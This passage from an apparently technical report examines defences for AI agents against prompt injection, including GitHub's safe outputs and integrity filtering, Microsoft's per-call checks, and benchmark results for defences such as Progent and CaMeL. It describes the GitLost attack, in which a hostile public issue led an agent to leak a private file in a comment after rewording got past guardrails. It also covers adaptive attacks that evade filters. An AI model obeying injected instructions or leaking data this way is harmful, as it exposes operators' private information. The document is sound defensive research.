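GitHub calls its fixed action set "safe outputs". The maintainers declare which kinds of change the agent may request, such as adding a label, posting a comment or opening a pull request. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining a public repository, explains that the system blocks any kind of change not on this list. An agent that may only add labels can't close an issue, even if an attacker injects an instruction to do so.

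GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines the separation between reading and writing formally. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for connecting agents to tools.) Let *P* be the set of permissions that the agent's job holds and *W* the set of all permissions to write to GitHub. Every workflow must satisfy

*P* ∩ *W* = ∅,

so the agent's job never holds a write permission. The jobs that carry out its requests should each hold only the permissions they need. A job that creates issues, for example, doesn't need permission to change code. Requests may pass between the two sides only as files that GitHub Actions stores, which leaves a record of what the agent asked for.

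Code also limits how many changes each run can make. *Under the hood* gives the example of an agent that may open at most three pull requests. A separate setting caps the number of runs in a given period, which matters when strangers can start them. Rojas reports a default spending limit of $10 per run, so without a cap on runs, 100 hostile issues could still cost a project up to $1,000.

Before a change takes effect, code cleans its content. It can remove links to unapproved sites and text that looks like a password or access key. The specification rates this as highly effective for secrets registered with GitHub but less effective for other credentials, because a new format may not match any known pattern. Operators can also run an agent in a preview mode, which reports the changes it would make without making them.

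The specification also acknowledges that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits. For the labelling agent, that means a wrong label. If the maintainers also allow comments, the cap on the number of comments doesn't limit what a comment can disclose.

### Integrity filtering

GitHub uses safe outputs to limit what an agent can change and integrity filtering to limit what it can read. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes five levels of trust. The level of an issue, comment, pull request or commit depends on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has vetted it.

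| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no previous connection to the project |
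| Blocked | Content from accounts that the operator has blocked |

The operator sets a minimum level for each workflow. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes everything below that level from each result, so an agent listing issues may see fewer than a maintainer would. The gateway logs each removal so the operator can check whether the filter is hiding useful material. GitHub's reference page lists "approved" as the default minimum for public repositories. Private repositories have no minimum by default.

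GitHub's filter avoids the over-labelling that occurs in FIDES. An agent that reads only approved content doesn't have to lose authority partway through a run, since nothing less trusted enters its conversation. But the filter removes a stranger's text completely, so it doesn't help an agent whose task depends on that text. FIDES can hide the text in a variable and still have a quarantined model extract something from it.

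Guards and a reference monitor do the filtering. Each guard is written for one data source and labels the data from it. GitHub's guard, for instance, labels a collaborator's review comment as approved. The reference monitor then compares those labels with the agent's own, without interpreting them. To add a company's Slack messages, a developer would write a new guard for Slack and leave the monitor unchanged. This keeps the monitor small, but the monitor would not catch an error in a guard's labels.

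The monitor's rules use sets of tags. Let *S*(*x*) be the secrecy tags on *x*, which record the private sources it draws on, and let *I*(*x*) be its integrity tags, where more tags mean more trust. For an agent *a*, *I*(*a*) is the minimum that the operator has set. The agent may read an item *d* only if

*S*(*d*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*d*) ⊇ *I*(*a*),

and may write to *d* only if

*S*(*d*) ⊇ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*d*) ⊆ *I*(*a*).

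The secrecy condition in the writing rule turned out to matter most. It stops an agent cleared to read a private repository from writing anywhere public.

The safe outputs specification applies the same levels to notes that an agent saves between runs. It keeps the notes from each level in a separate branch, so a run that reads only approved content doesn't pick up a false claim that an earlier run saved from a stranger's text.

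### How endorsements and blocks combine

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of a particular item. GitHub's reference page lists the rules in order, and the gateway applies the first one that fits:

1. If the operator has blocked the author, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", its level drops to none.
3. If the author is on the operator's list of trusted users, the item rises to at least approved.
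4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", it also rises to at least approved.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its original level.

A stranger's bug report, for example, starts at the level "none". If a maintainer reads it and adds the approval label, an agent that accepts only approved content can see it. If a colleague then adds the refusal label, the report drops back to "none", whether or not the approval label is still there. Nobody can endorse an item from a blocked author.

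Maintainers can also turn on endorsement by emoji, which lets a thumbs-up from an owner, member or collaborator raise an item to approved and a thumbs-down lower it. If an item has both, the thumbs-down takes precedence. This is convenient, but a thumbs-up on GitHub often just means "I have this problem too". A maintainer who forgets that the reaction also counts as approval could endorse a hostile comment by agreeing with it.

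An agent that adds labels could also endorse a stranger's issue if its permitted labels include the approval label, because the rule depends on whether the item has that label. A second agent that changes code might then read the issue as approved content. The maintainers need to exclude any label that grants trust from the labelling agent's permitted labels.

The filter also has a gap before the agent starts, when some workflows run preparatory steps that fetch material from GitHub. A proxy filters those requests, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, not the lists of blocked and trusted users or either kind of label. A preparatory step could therefore fetch an item that a maintainer has refused and pass it to the agent.

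### What a triage agent has to read

Under the default setting, "approved", the agent meant to label issues from the public would see only those from the project's own team, which need sorting least. Maintainers could endorse each outside issue by hand, but anyone who has read an issue closely enough to endorse it could label it correctly at the same time.

GitHub Next suggests "unapproved" for triage, to let in regular contributors and keep out unknown accounts. This excludes many of the people who report bugs, because users who have never contributed to the software have the level "none". It also gives only modest protection, because an attacker can become a contributor by getting a small correction merged, or can steal an existing contributor's account. GitHub Next acknowledges the same weakness at the higher "approved" level, since the filter would treat everything posted from a maintainer's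 stolen account as approved.

At "none", the agent sees every issue. GitHub recommends this level for jobs such as spotting spam, provided that someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied. Requiring review would defeat the purpose of an automatic labeller, but a project might reasonably skip it when the agent can only output one of five harmless labels.

*Example* describes a triage agent called Repo Assist, which GitHub recommends as a starting point for public repositories. The guide says that Repo Assist sees all incoming content, but sets its minimum to "unapproved", which should hide issues opened by people with no previous connection to the project. Both could be true if the workflow puts the new issue's text into the prompt. The input-cleaning step produces a copy of the text for this purpose, and the filter presumably never examines that copy because it works on the results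 of tool calls. The filter would then protect Repo Assist from hostile text elsewhere in the repository, but not from the issue that started the run.

GitHub relies on safe outputs to make this acceptable. Repo Assist can label and comment but can't open a pull request or close an issue, because the workflow doesn't declare those actions. This works well as long as the agent can't do harm by combining its permitted actions with what it can read.

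### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma demonstrated a combination that was not harmless. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with four relevant features:

- It started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

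Noma's researchers filed an issue in the public repository, and an existing automation assigned it, which started the agent. The agent followed instructions in the issue, fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. Anyone able to open an issue could have done the same without an account in the organisation or stolen credentials. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, but Levi found that the model complied after he varied the request.

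The agent never exceeded its permissions. Its token allowed it to read the private file. The workflow had declared comments as a safe output, and the agent posted one in the expected place. A filter that removes access keys and suspicious links would leave a page of ordinary documentation unchanged. Read-only access did not help either, because the attacker wanted information and the agent could leak it through the permitted comment.

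To stop the leak, a check would have had to connect the agent's read of the private file with its write to the public issue. In the notation above, the file has a secrecy tag for its repository, and an agent cleared to read it has the same tag in *S*(*a*). The writing rule requires *S*(*d*) ⊇ *S*(*a*), but a public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule forbids the comment. This holds whatever the comment contains and whether or not the model detects the attack.

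GitHub had built the labels for this check but had not switched the check on. GitHub Next wrote that the system "currently tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows" and that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories. GitLost exploited that limitation. A stricter integrity minimum could have hidden the malicious issue, but it would also have hidden the legitimate issues that the agent was there to answer.

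### Whether the fault lay in the defaults

The vulnerable workflow needed access that GitHub doesn't grant by default. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent can read other repositories only with a personal access token that has access to them. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* also requires explicit authentication for workflows that reach beyond their own repository. Someone therefore had to both give the agent a token that could read private code and allow it to comment in public.

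Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames the leak on an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. That seems fair to GitHub, but incomplete. The integrity filter's list of permitted repositories defaults to "all", meaning every repository the token can reach, so an operator who supplied a broad token got no further restriction unless they configured one. No filter setting would have enforced secrecy, because the part of the system that handles secrecy didn't yet block anything.

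Operators also have good reasons to want this access. GitHub (2026) quoted an executive at the car retailer Carvana in its June announcement of the public preview, praising the tool for handling changes that span multiple repositories. An agent that answers a bug report about one component may need to read another's private code. The mistake in the GitLost workflow was easy to make because each permission makes sense on its own.

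It also broke Meta's Rule of Two, since the agent had all three properties. To follow the rule, an operator could have removed the token for the private repositories or required approval for each comment.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish but didn't respond to questions from The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it at the time of the report. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma also recommended giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they can disclose in public, especially in replies to issues.

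The Next Web says GitLost has no fix in code. This is true of the injection, but code can block the leak by comparing the source's visibility with the destination's.

### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub soon had such a check in place. GitHub's *feat* (2026) records a change to the tool's code that the developers merged on 12 July, six days after Levi's post. The change adds a setting for workflows that deliberately send private data to public places, which the gateway now guards against by default. One protection can restrict an agent to public repositories during a run, and another depends on who can see the place where a tool is about to write.

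An operator can exempt particular tool servers from the destination check or, outside strict mode, turn off both protections for the whole workflow. The description of the change doesn't mention GitLost, and GitHub's gateway specification already included both protections, so GitHub had probably begun this work before Noma published.

If these protections work as described, they would stop a workflow configured like Noma's from posting the private file. The documentation for the gateway, GitHub's *gh aw mcpg*, now lists leaks of private data among the things its policies control. It describes policies for servers that supply data, which limit what the agent can read, and policies for servers that receive data, which limit where the agent can write.

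Rojas reports that the general release in October added enclaves, isolated environments designed to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. Agents can also run inside very small virtual machines, which separate them from the rest of the system more strongly than containers do. An operator can require a person to review the agent's requests before any job with write permission runs, although this brings back the delays and reviewer fatigue that come with any approval step.

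On the tool's front page, GitHub now warns about agents that combine access to private data with untrusted text and a way to send information out, as the GitLost workflow did. It also promises six layers of security that prevent agents from leaking private data. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) shows why that promise is too broad: the protections don't cover workflows that grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs, so they depend on how the operator configures each workflow.

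Custom jobs need particular care because they can use the agent's output in any way. If a custom job pastes the agent's reply into a shell command, it recreates the prompt-to-script flaw that accounted for most of the exposed workflows in Wang and colleagues' survey. That job might have write permission even though the agent does not.

### Microsoft's check on each tool call

GitHub holds an agent's changes until the agent has finished. In January 2026, Microsoft described a different approach for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. Before an agent uses a tool or searches its stored documents, Copilot Studio sends a webhook to Microsoft Defender, Microsoft's security service. The webhook contains the planned action and its arguments, the results of earlier steps, and information about the user or event that started the run. Defender then allows or blocks the action.

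Microsoft's main example is a finance agent that starts whenever an email reaches a company's invoice address. The agent can record payment details in a customer database, send a confirmation to the sender, and search an internal policy document to answer questions on topics such as refunds. A hostile email posing as an invoice leads the agent to plan a search for unrelated sensitive information and then a reply to the attacker. Defender blocks the search before it runs, so the information never enters the agent's conversation. It also logs the attempt and alerts the security team.

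In a second example, someone inside the company plants instructions in a shared document, and the agent reads a confidential file that the attacker couldn't open. Defender blocks the attempt to email the file's contents outside the company. As in GitLost, the agent has already read the file, but Defender catches the leak in time because it examines every action, not only those that look dangerous on their own.

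Judging each call by its purpose has an advantage in the invoice case. The policy document is there partly so the agent can answer outsiders' questions, so a rule against sending them any of it would stop the agent from doing its job. But if the rule allowed all of it, an attacker could ask for anything in it. Labels on separate passages could solve this, but someone would have to write and maintain them. A service that checks what the sender is asking for can, in principle, allow a question about payment terms and block a search for something unrelated.

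However, an operator can't predict what Defender will allow. Microsoft writes that Defender evaluates the "intent and destination" of each action, and judging intent requires interpretation, which can be wrong. Defender also receives context from the triggering email, so an attacker writes part of the evidence. Microsoft presents its examples as realistic scenarios and doesn't report how often Defender misses attacks or blocks legitimate calls. GitHub's secrecy rule is cruder and will block some harmless comments, but an operator can tell from the labels alone that a private file won't reach a public issue through a tool the rule covers.

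## How well do these defences do in tests, and what do they cost?

Progent and CaMeL both date from 2025, and their designers reported strong results. Shi and colleagues found that 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent kept its utility on both benchmarks, and only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

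CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the protected agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The protected agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL lowers other models' scores far more. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 completed 90.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence but only 43.5% with CaMeL. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used three of AgentDojo's four settings, DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 89.5% to 38.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 40.4%. Using a capable model is evidently not enough for an operator to count on 77%. Perhaps o3 was unusually good at writing a whole program in advance, or CaMeL's prompts suited it, but nobody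 has separated these explanations.

FIDES is harder to compare with the other defences because neither of the two newer benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, included it. It completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without approvals in the PRUDENTIA study and raised token use 29.6-fold in Foerster and colleagues' screen-based tests, but these settings are very different.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

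AgentDojo's standard attack is a single fixed text, so a defence can score well by recognising that text or because the model has learned to ignore it.

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences relied on prompting, training or filtering, and attack success against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. Narisetty and colleagues report that success passed 95% against two methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request, and reached 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Human testers reached 100%.

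Ma and colleagues point out that the attackers' automated search could use experts' feedback, the defence's internal scores and the agent's own reasoning. The results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also did not test any defence that restricts the agent's actions from outside the model, so their study does not show whether Progent or CaMeL would do better.

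### Progent under an attack designed for it

Shi and colleagues had already attacked the language model that updates policies in their own system, Progent. With an agent running on GPT-4o, attack success rates stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings with every hostile goal in the same setting, and ran the whole set three times.

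| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack, which used hostile text to try to get the policy-writing model to permit a harmful action, did worse than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to make the action look safe to the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to act, so the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

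The office workspace results cannot show whether Progent improves security, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. With that workspace excluded, Progent still greatly reduces attack success, from roughly 39% to 6%, or 4% under the adaptive attack.

Under the standard attack, Progent left utility unchanged in the bank setting but reduced it from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace. It also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and then reconsidered it after each tool call. A fixed policy, written once for a standing instruction, would avoid most of the extra calls.

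This is a small study of one weak model and one attack template. It doesn't test attacks built entirely from actions the policy allows, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next experiment. The three runs agreed closely, but they all used the same tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the results would hold for other tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on this kind of design, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

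### An automatic adaptive attacker

AutoDojo makes adaptive testing cheaper to repeat. One language model writes a hostile text, the benchmark places it where the agent will read it, and the model learns only how many times the attack succeeded. It uses that count to write a better version. After six rounds, the benchmark keeps the most successful new text. Ma and colleagues ran this against ten defences and five models. The results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo include:

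| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (plan, with a model judging changes) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard no longer scored perfectly once the attacker could adapt. The filter is designed to catch attacks that look like instructions, but the new attacks looked like ordinary data. In one case, an agent paying a bill accepted the attacker's account as the payee. Retraining PIGuard on these examples would help only until the attacker searched again for attacks that get past it.

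Adaptive attacks barely changed the attack success rates against Progent and CaMeL, but more than doubled the rate against DRIFT. The rate can fall, as it did for Progent, because AutoDojo has to report the result for a newly written text even if the old one worked better. A real attacker could go back to the old text, so a lower rate doesn't mean that adapting makes an attacker weaker. Ma and colleagues find that adaptive attacks generally do better against defences that use a model to make judgements during the run.

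Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups: those where the request states the action and all its details, those where some details come from outside text, and those where outside text determines the action itself. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of cases respectively. The success rates of adaptive attacks on PIGuard rose in the same order, from 17.3% to 54.2%.

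Labelling an issue belongs in the middle group, since the operator names the action and the details come from the issue. "Deal with this email" belongs in the last group. For the three models in the main comparison, Progent kept attack success below 11% in every group. But with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded in 5 of the 24 most open cases (20.8%). The sample is too small to estimate a reliable rate, but it shows that Progent's policy doesn't always stop the attack when the request is so vague. On many such tasks, the policy allowed only read-only tools, which blocks the attacker and presumably the user's task as well.

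### Needless blocking on open-ended tasks

CaMeL's complete failure on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks was the extreme case. Li and colleagues found that more flexible defences also blocked a great deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
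| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent reduced utility by only 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points in AutoDojo's tests on AgentDojo, which makes its losses on AgentDyn striking. Li and colleagues blame the number of tools. An AgentDyn task offers about 33 on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent's policy-writing model struggles to choose the right permissions among them. The runs are also about twice as long, so mistakes accumulate until Progent has blocked nearly every useful tool. PIGuard fails because it removes helpful instructions along with hostile ones.

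With GPT-4o, attacks on Progent succeeded only 1.7% of the time, but that rate comes from an agent that completed one task in fifteen.

### Keeping more of the agent's usefulness

Several designs from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan freely but restricts where sensitive values may come from. Before the run, a model given only trusted text chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. For example, a rule might require a payment's recipient to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's own records. Code then checks each value against the permitted sources. A rule can also restrict an argument to a fixed set of values, which for the labelling agent would be the five labels.

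Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 46.7% with no defence. The standard attack succeeded against ROPE 0.3% of the time. AutoDojo's tests of ROPE on the same model and benchmark found 43.3% completion and 2.1% attack success, so small differences between published figures don't mean much. ROPE can't stop an injection from making the agent choose one permitted value over another, and it rejects correct values that the agent calculated rather than copied.

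*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a separate worker agent. The main agent receives only values in a declared format, never the raw result. The system runs further checks when a worker tries to call more tools. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on Agent Security Bench. Utility on AgentDojo was slightly higher with the defence (64.4%) than without it (63.5%), perhaps because the main agent had less irrelevant text to read.

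Zhang and Lu's ATrust, from November 2026, uses a small trained model to pick out the parts of each tool result that the task needs. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it cut attack success from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed 61.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without the defence. Token use rose by only 9% to 16%. But with GPT-4o-mini, an attack designed to mislead the trained model about what to trust raised attack success from 3.6% to 12.1%.

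The AgentDyn, AutoDojo, ROPE and AGENTSYS papers share several authors, many of them at Washington University in St. Louis. AutoDojo rates ROPE among the most robust defences, but tests by an unconnected team would be more persuasive. However, members of the same group also built PIGuard and DRIFT, and they published results unfavourable to both.

### How far the tests resemble an event-triggered run

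Tasks in both AgentDyn and AgentDojo begin with a trusted user's request. Their scores are therefore a better guide to workflows where the model fetches the issue with a tool than to workflows that paste the issue into the prompt.

AgentDyn includes 20 GitHub tasks, but most resemble a personal assistant's work, such as accepting a repository invitation or managing access keys. The agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking, which makes the test close to an unattended run in that respect. GitInject, which tests live GitHub workflows, is closer to the real setting.

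An event's payload is present from the start, whereas hostile text in AgentDojo can arrive with a later tool result. Wen and colleagues found that in undefended AgentDojo runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the agent first read the hostile text in the first result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. An agent rereads its whole conversation before each decision, so early text has more chances to work, though the kinds of task may also differ between these groups. An average over all positions could therefore understate the risk for agents triggered by events.

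Attackers may also know more than the benchmarks assume. AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, and has to find one text that works across many requests. But on a public GitHub project, anyone can read the standing instruction in the workflow file, and the labels and comments show whether an attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues let the attacker tailor its text to each request, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard rose from 8.6% to 15.7% on the travel tasks, which had been the hardest to attack. The attacker also did better with more rounds, which a stranger on GitHub can get by filing more issues. Across all the tasks, its success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

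The mismatch can also make a defence look worse in tests than it would be in use. An agent with a single routine job, such as sorting issues, follows the same steps every time, so the AgentDyn scores probably overstate how much these designs would hinder it.

### Do better-trained models make these designs unnecessary?

The case for relying on training has become much stronger. Li and colleagues found that AgentDyn's standard attack succeeded 37.8% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o, but 5.0% against GPT-5.1, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% against GPT-5 mini. Their adaptive attacks raised the last three figures only to 5.6%, 3.0% and 2.1%. Those three models date from 2025, and Anthropic's later system cards report further gains.

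As models improve, external defences have fewer successful attacks left to prevent. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5% but also lowered utility by nearly 30 percentage points, a trade-off many operators would reasonably refuse. Li and colleagues, some of whom design architectural defences themselves, suggest that training the model could be more practical. They cite Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks and had a 9.0% attack success rate, both better than the results for the Llama model it was built from.

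But Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time. Li and colleagues think newer models have probably been trained on the standard attack text, and they describe the attacks in their benchmark, AgentDyn, as weak against the latest models. Low scores on AgentDyn may therefore be due as much to weak attacks as to resistant models. Choi and colleagues' tests give another reason for caution, since GPT-5.2 ignored almost every planted instruction but treated false data as true about half the time.

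Narisetty and colleagues object only that training can't guarantee protection, and they quote OpenAI's concession that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Wen and colleagues go further and argue that better instruction-following makes models more susceptible. The recent scores are evidence against this second claim, at least for the attacks researchers have tried.

Researchers who favour architectural defences disagree about how much of the defence to entrust to a model. Zhang and Lu argue that rigid rules discard information the agent needs, so they accept a trained model's judgement to keep it. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues conclude that the strongest protection comes from limiting where each tool-call argument may come from, because an attacker can keep rewording a text until a model accepts it. Evidence supports both positions. ATrust completes far more open-ended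 work than CaMeL, but attacks succeed more than three times as often when they target the model inside it.

The choice also depends on the agent's job. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Progent reduced adaptive attack success by 1.3 percentage points to 0.5%, the same rate as CaMeL, but it also reduced utility by 7 points. That may still be too large a loss for a general assistant. A fixed policy should reduce utility much less for an agent that only sorts issues, and it would still apply when the model's training fails to stop an attack.
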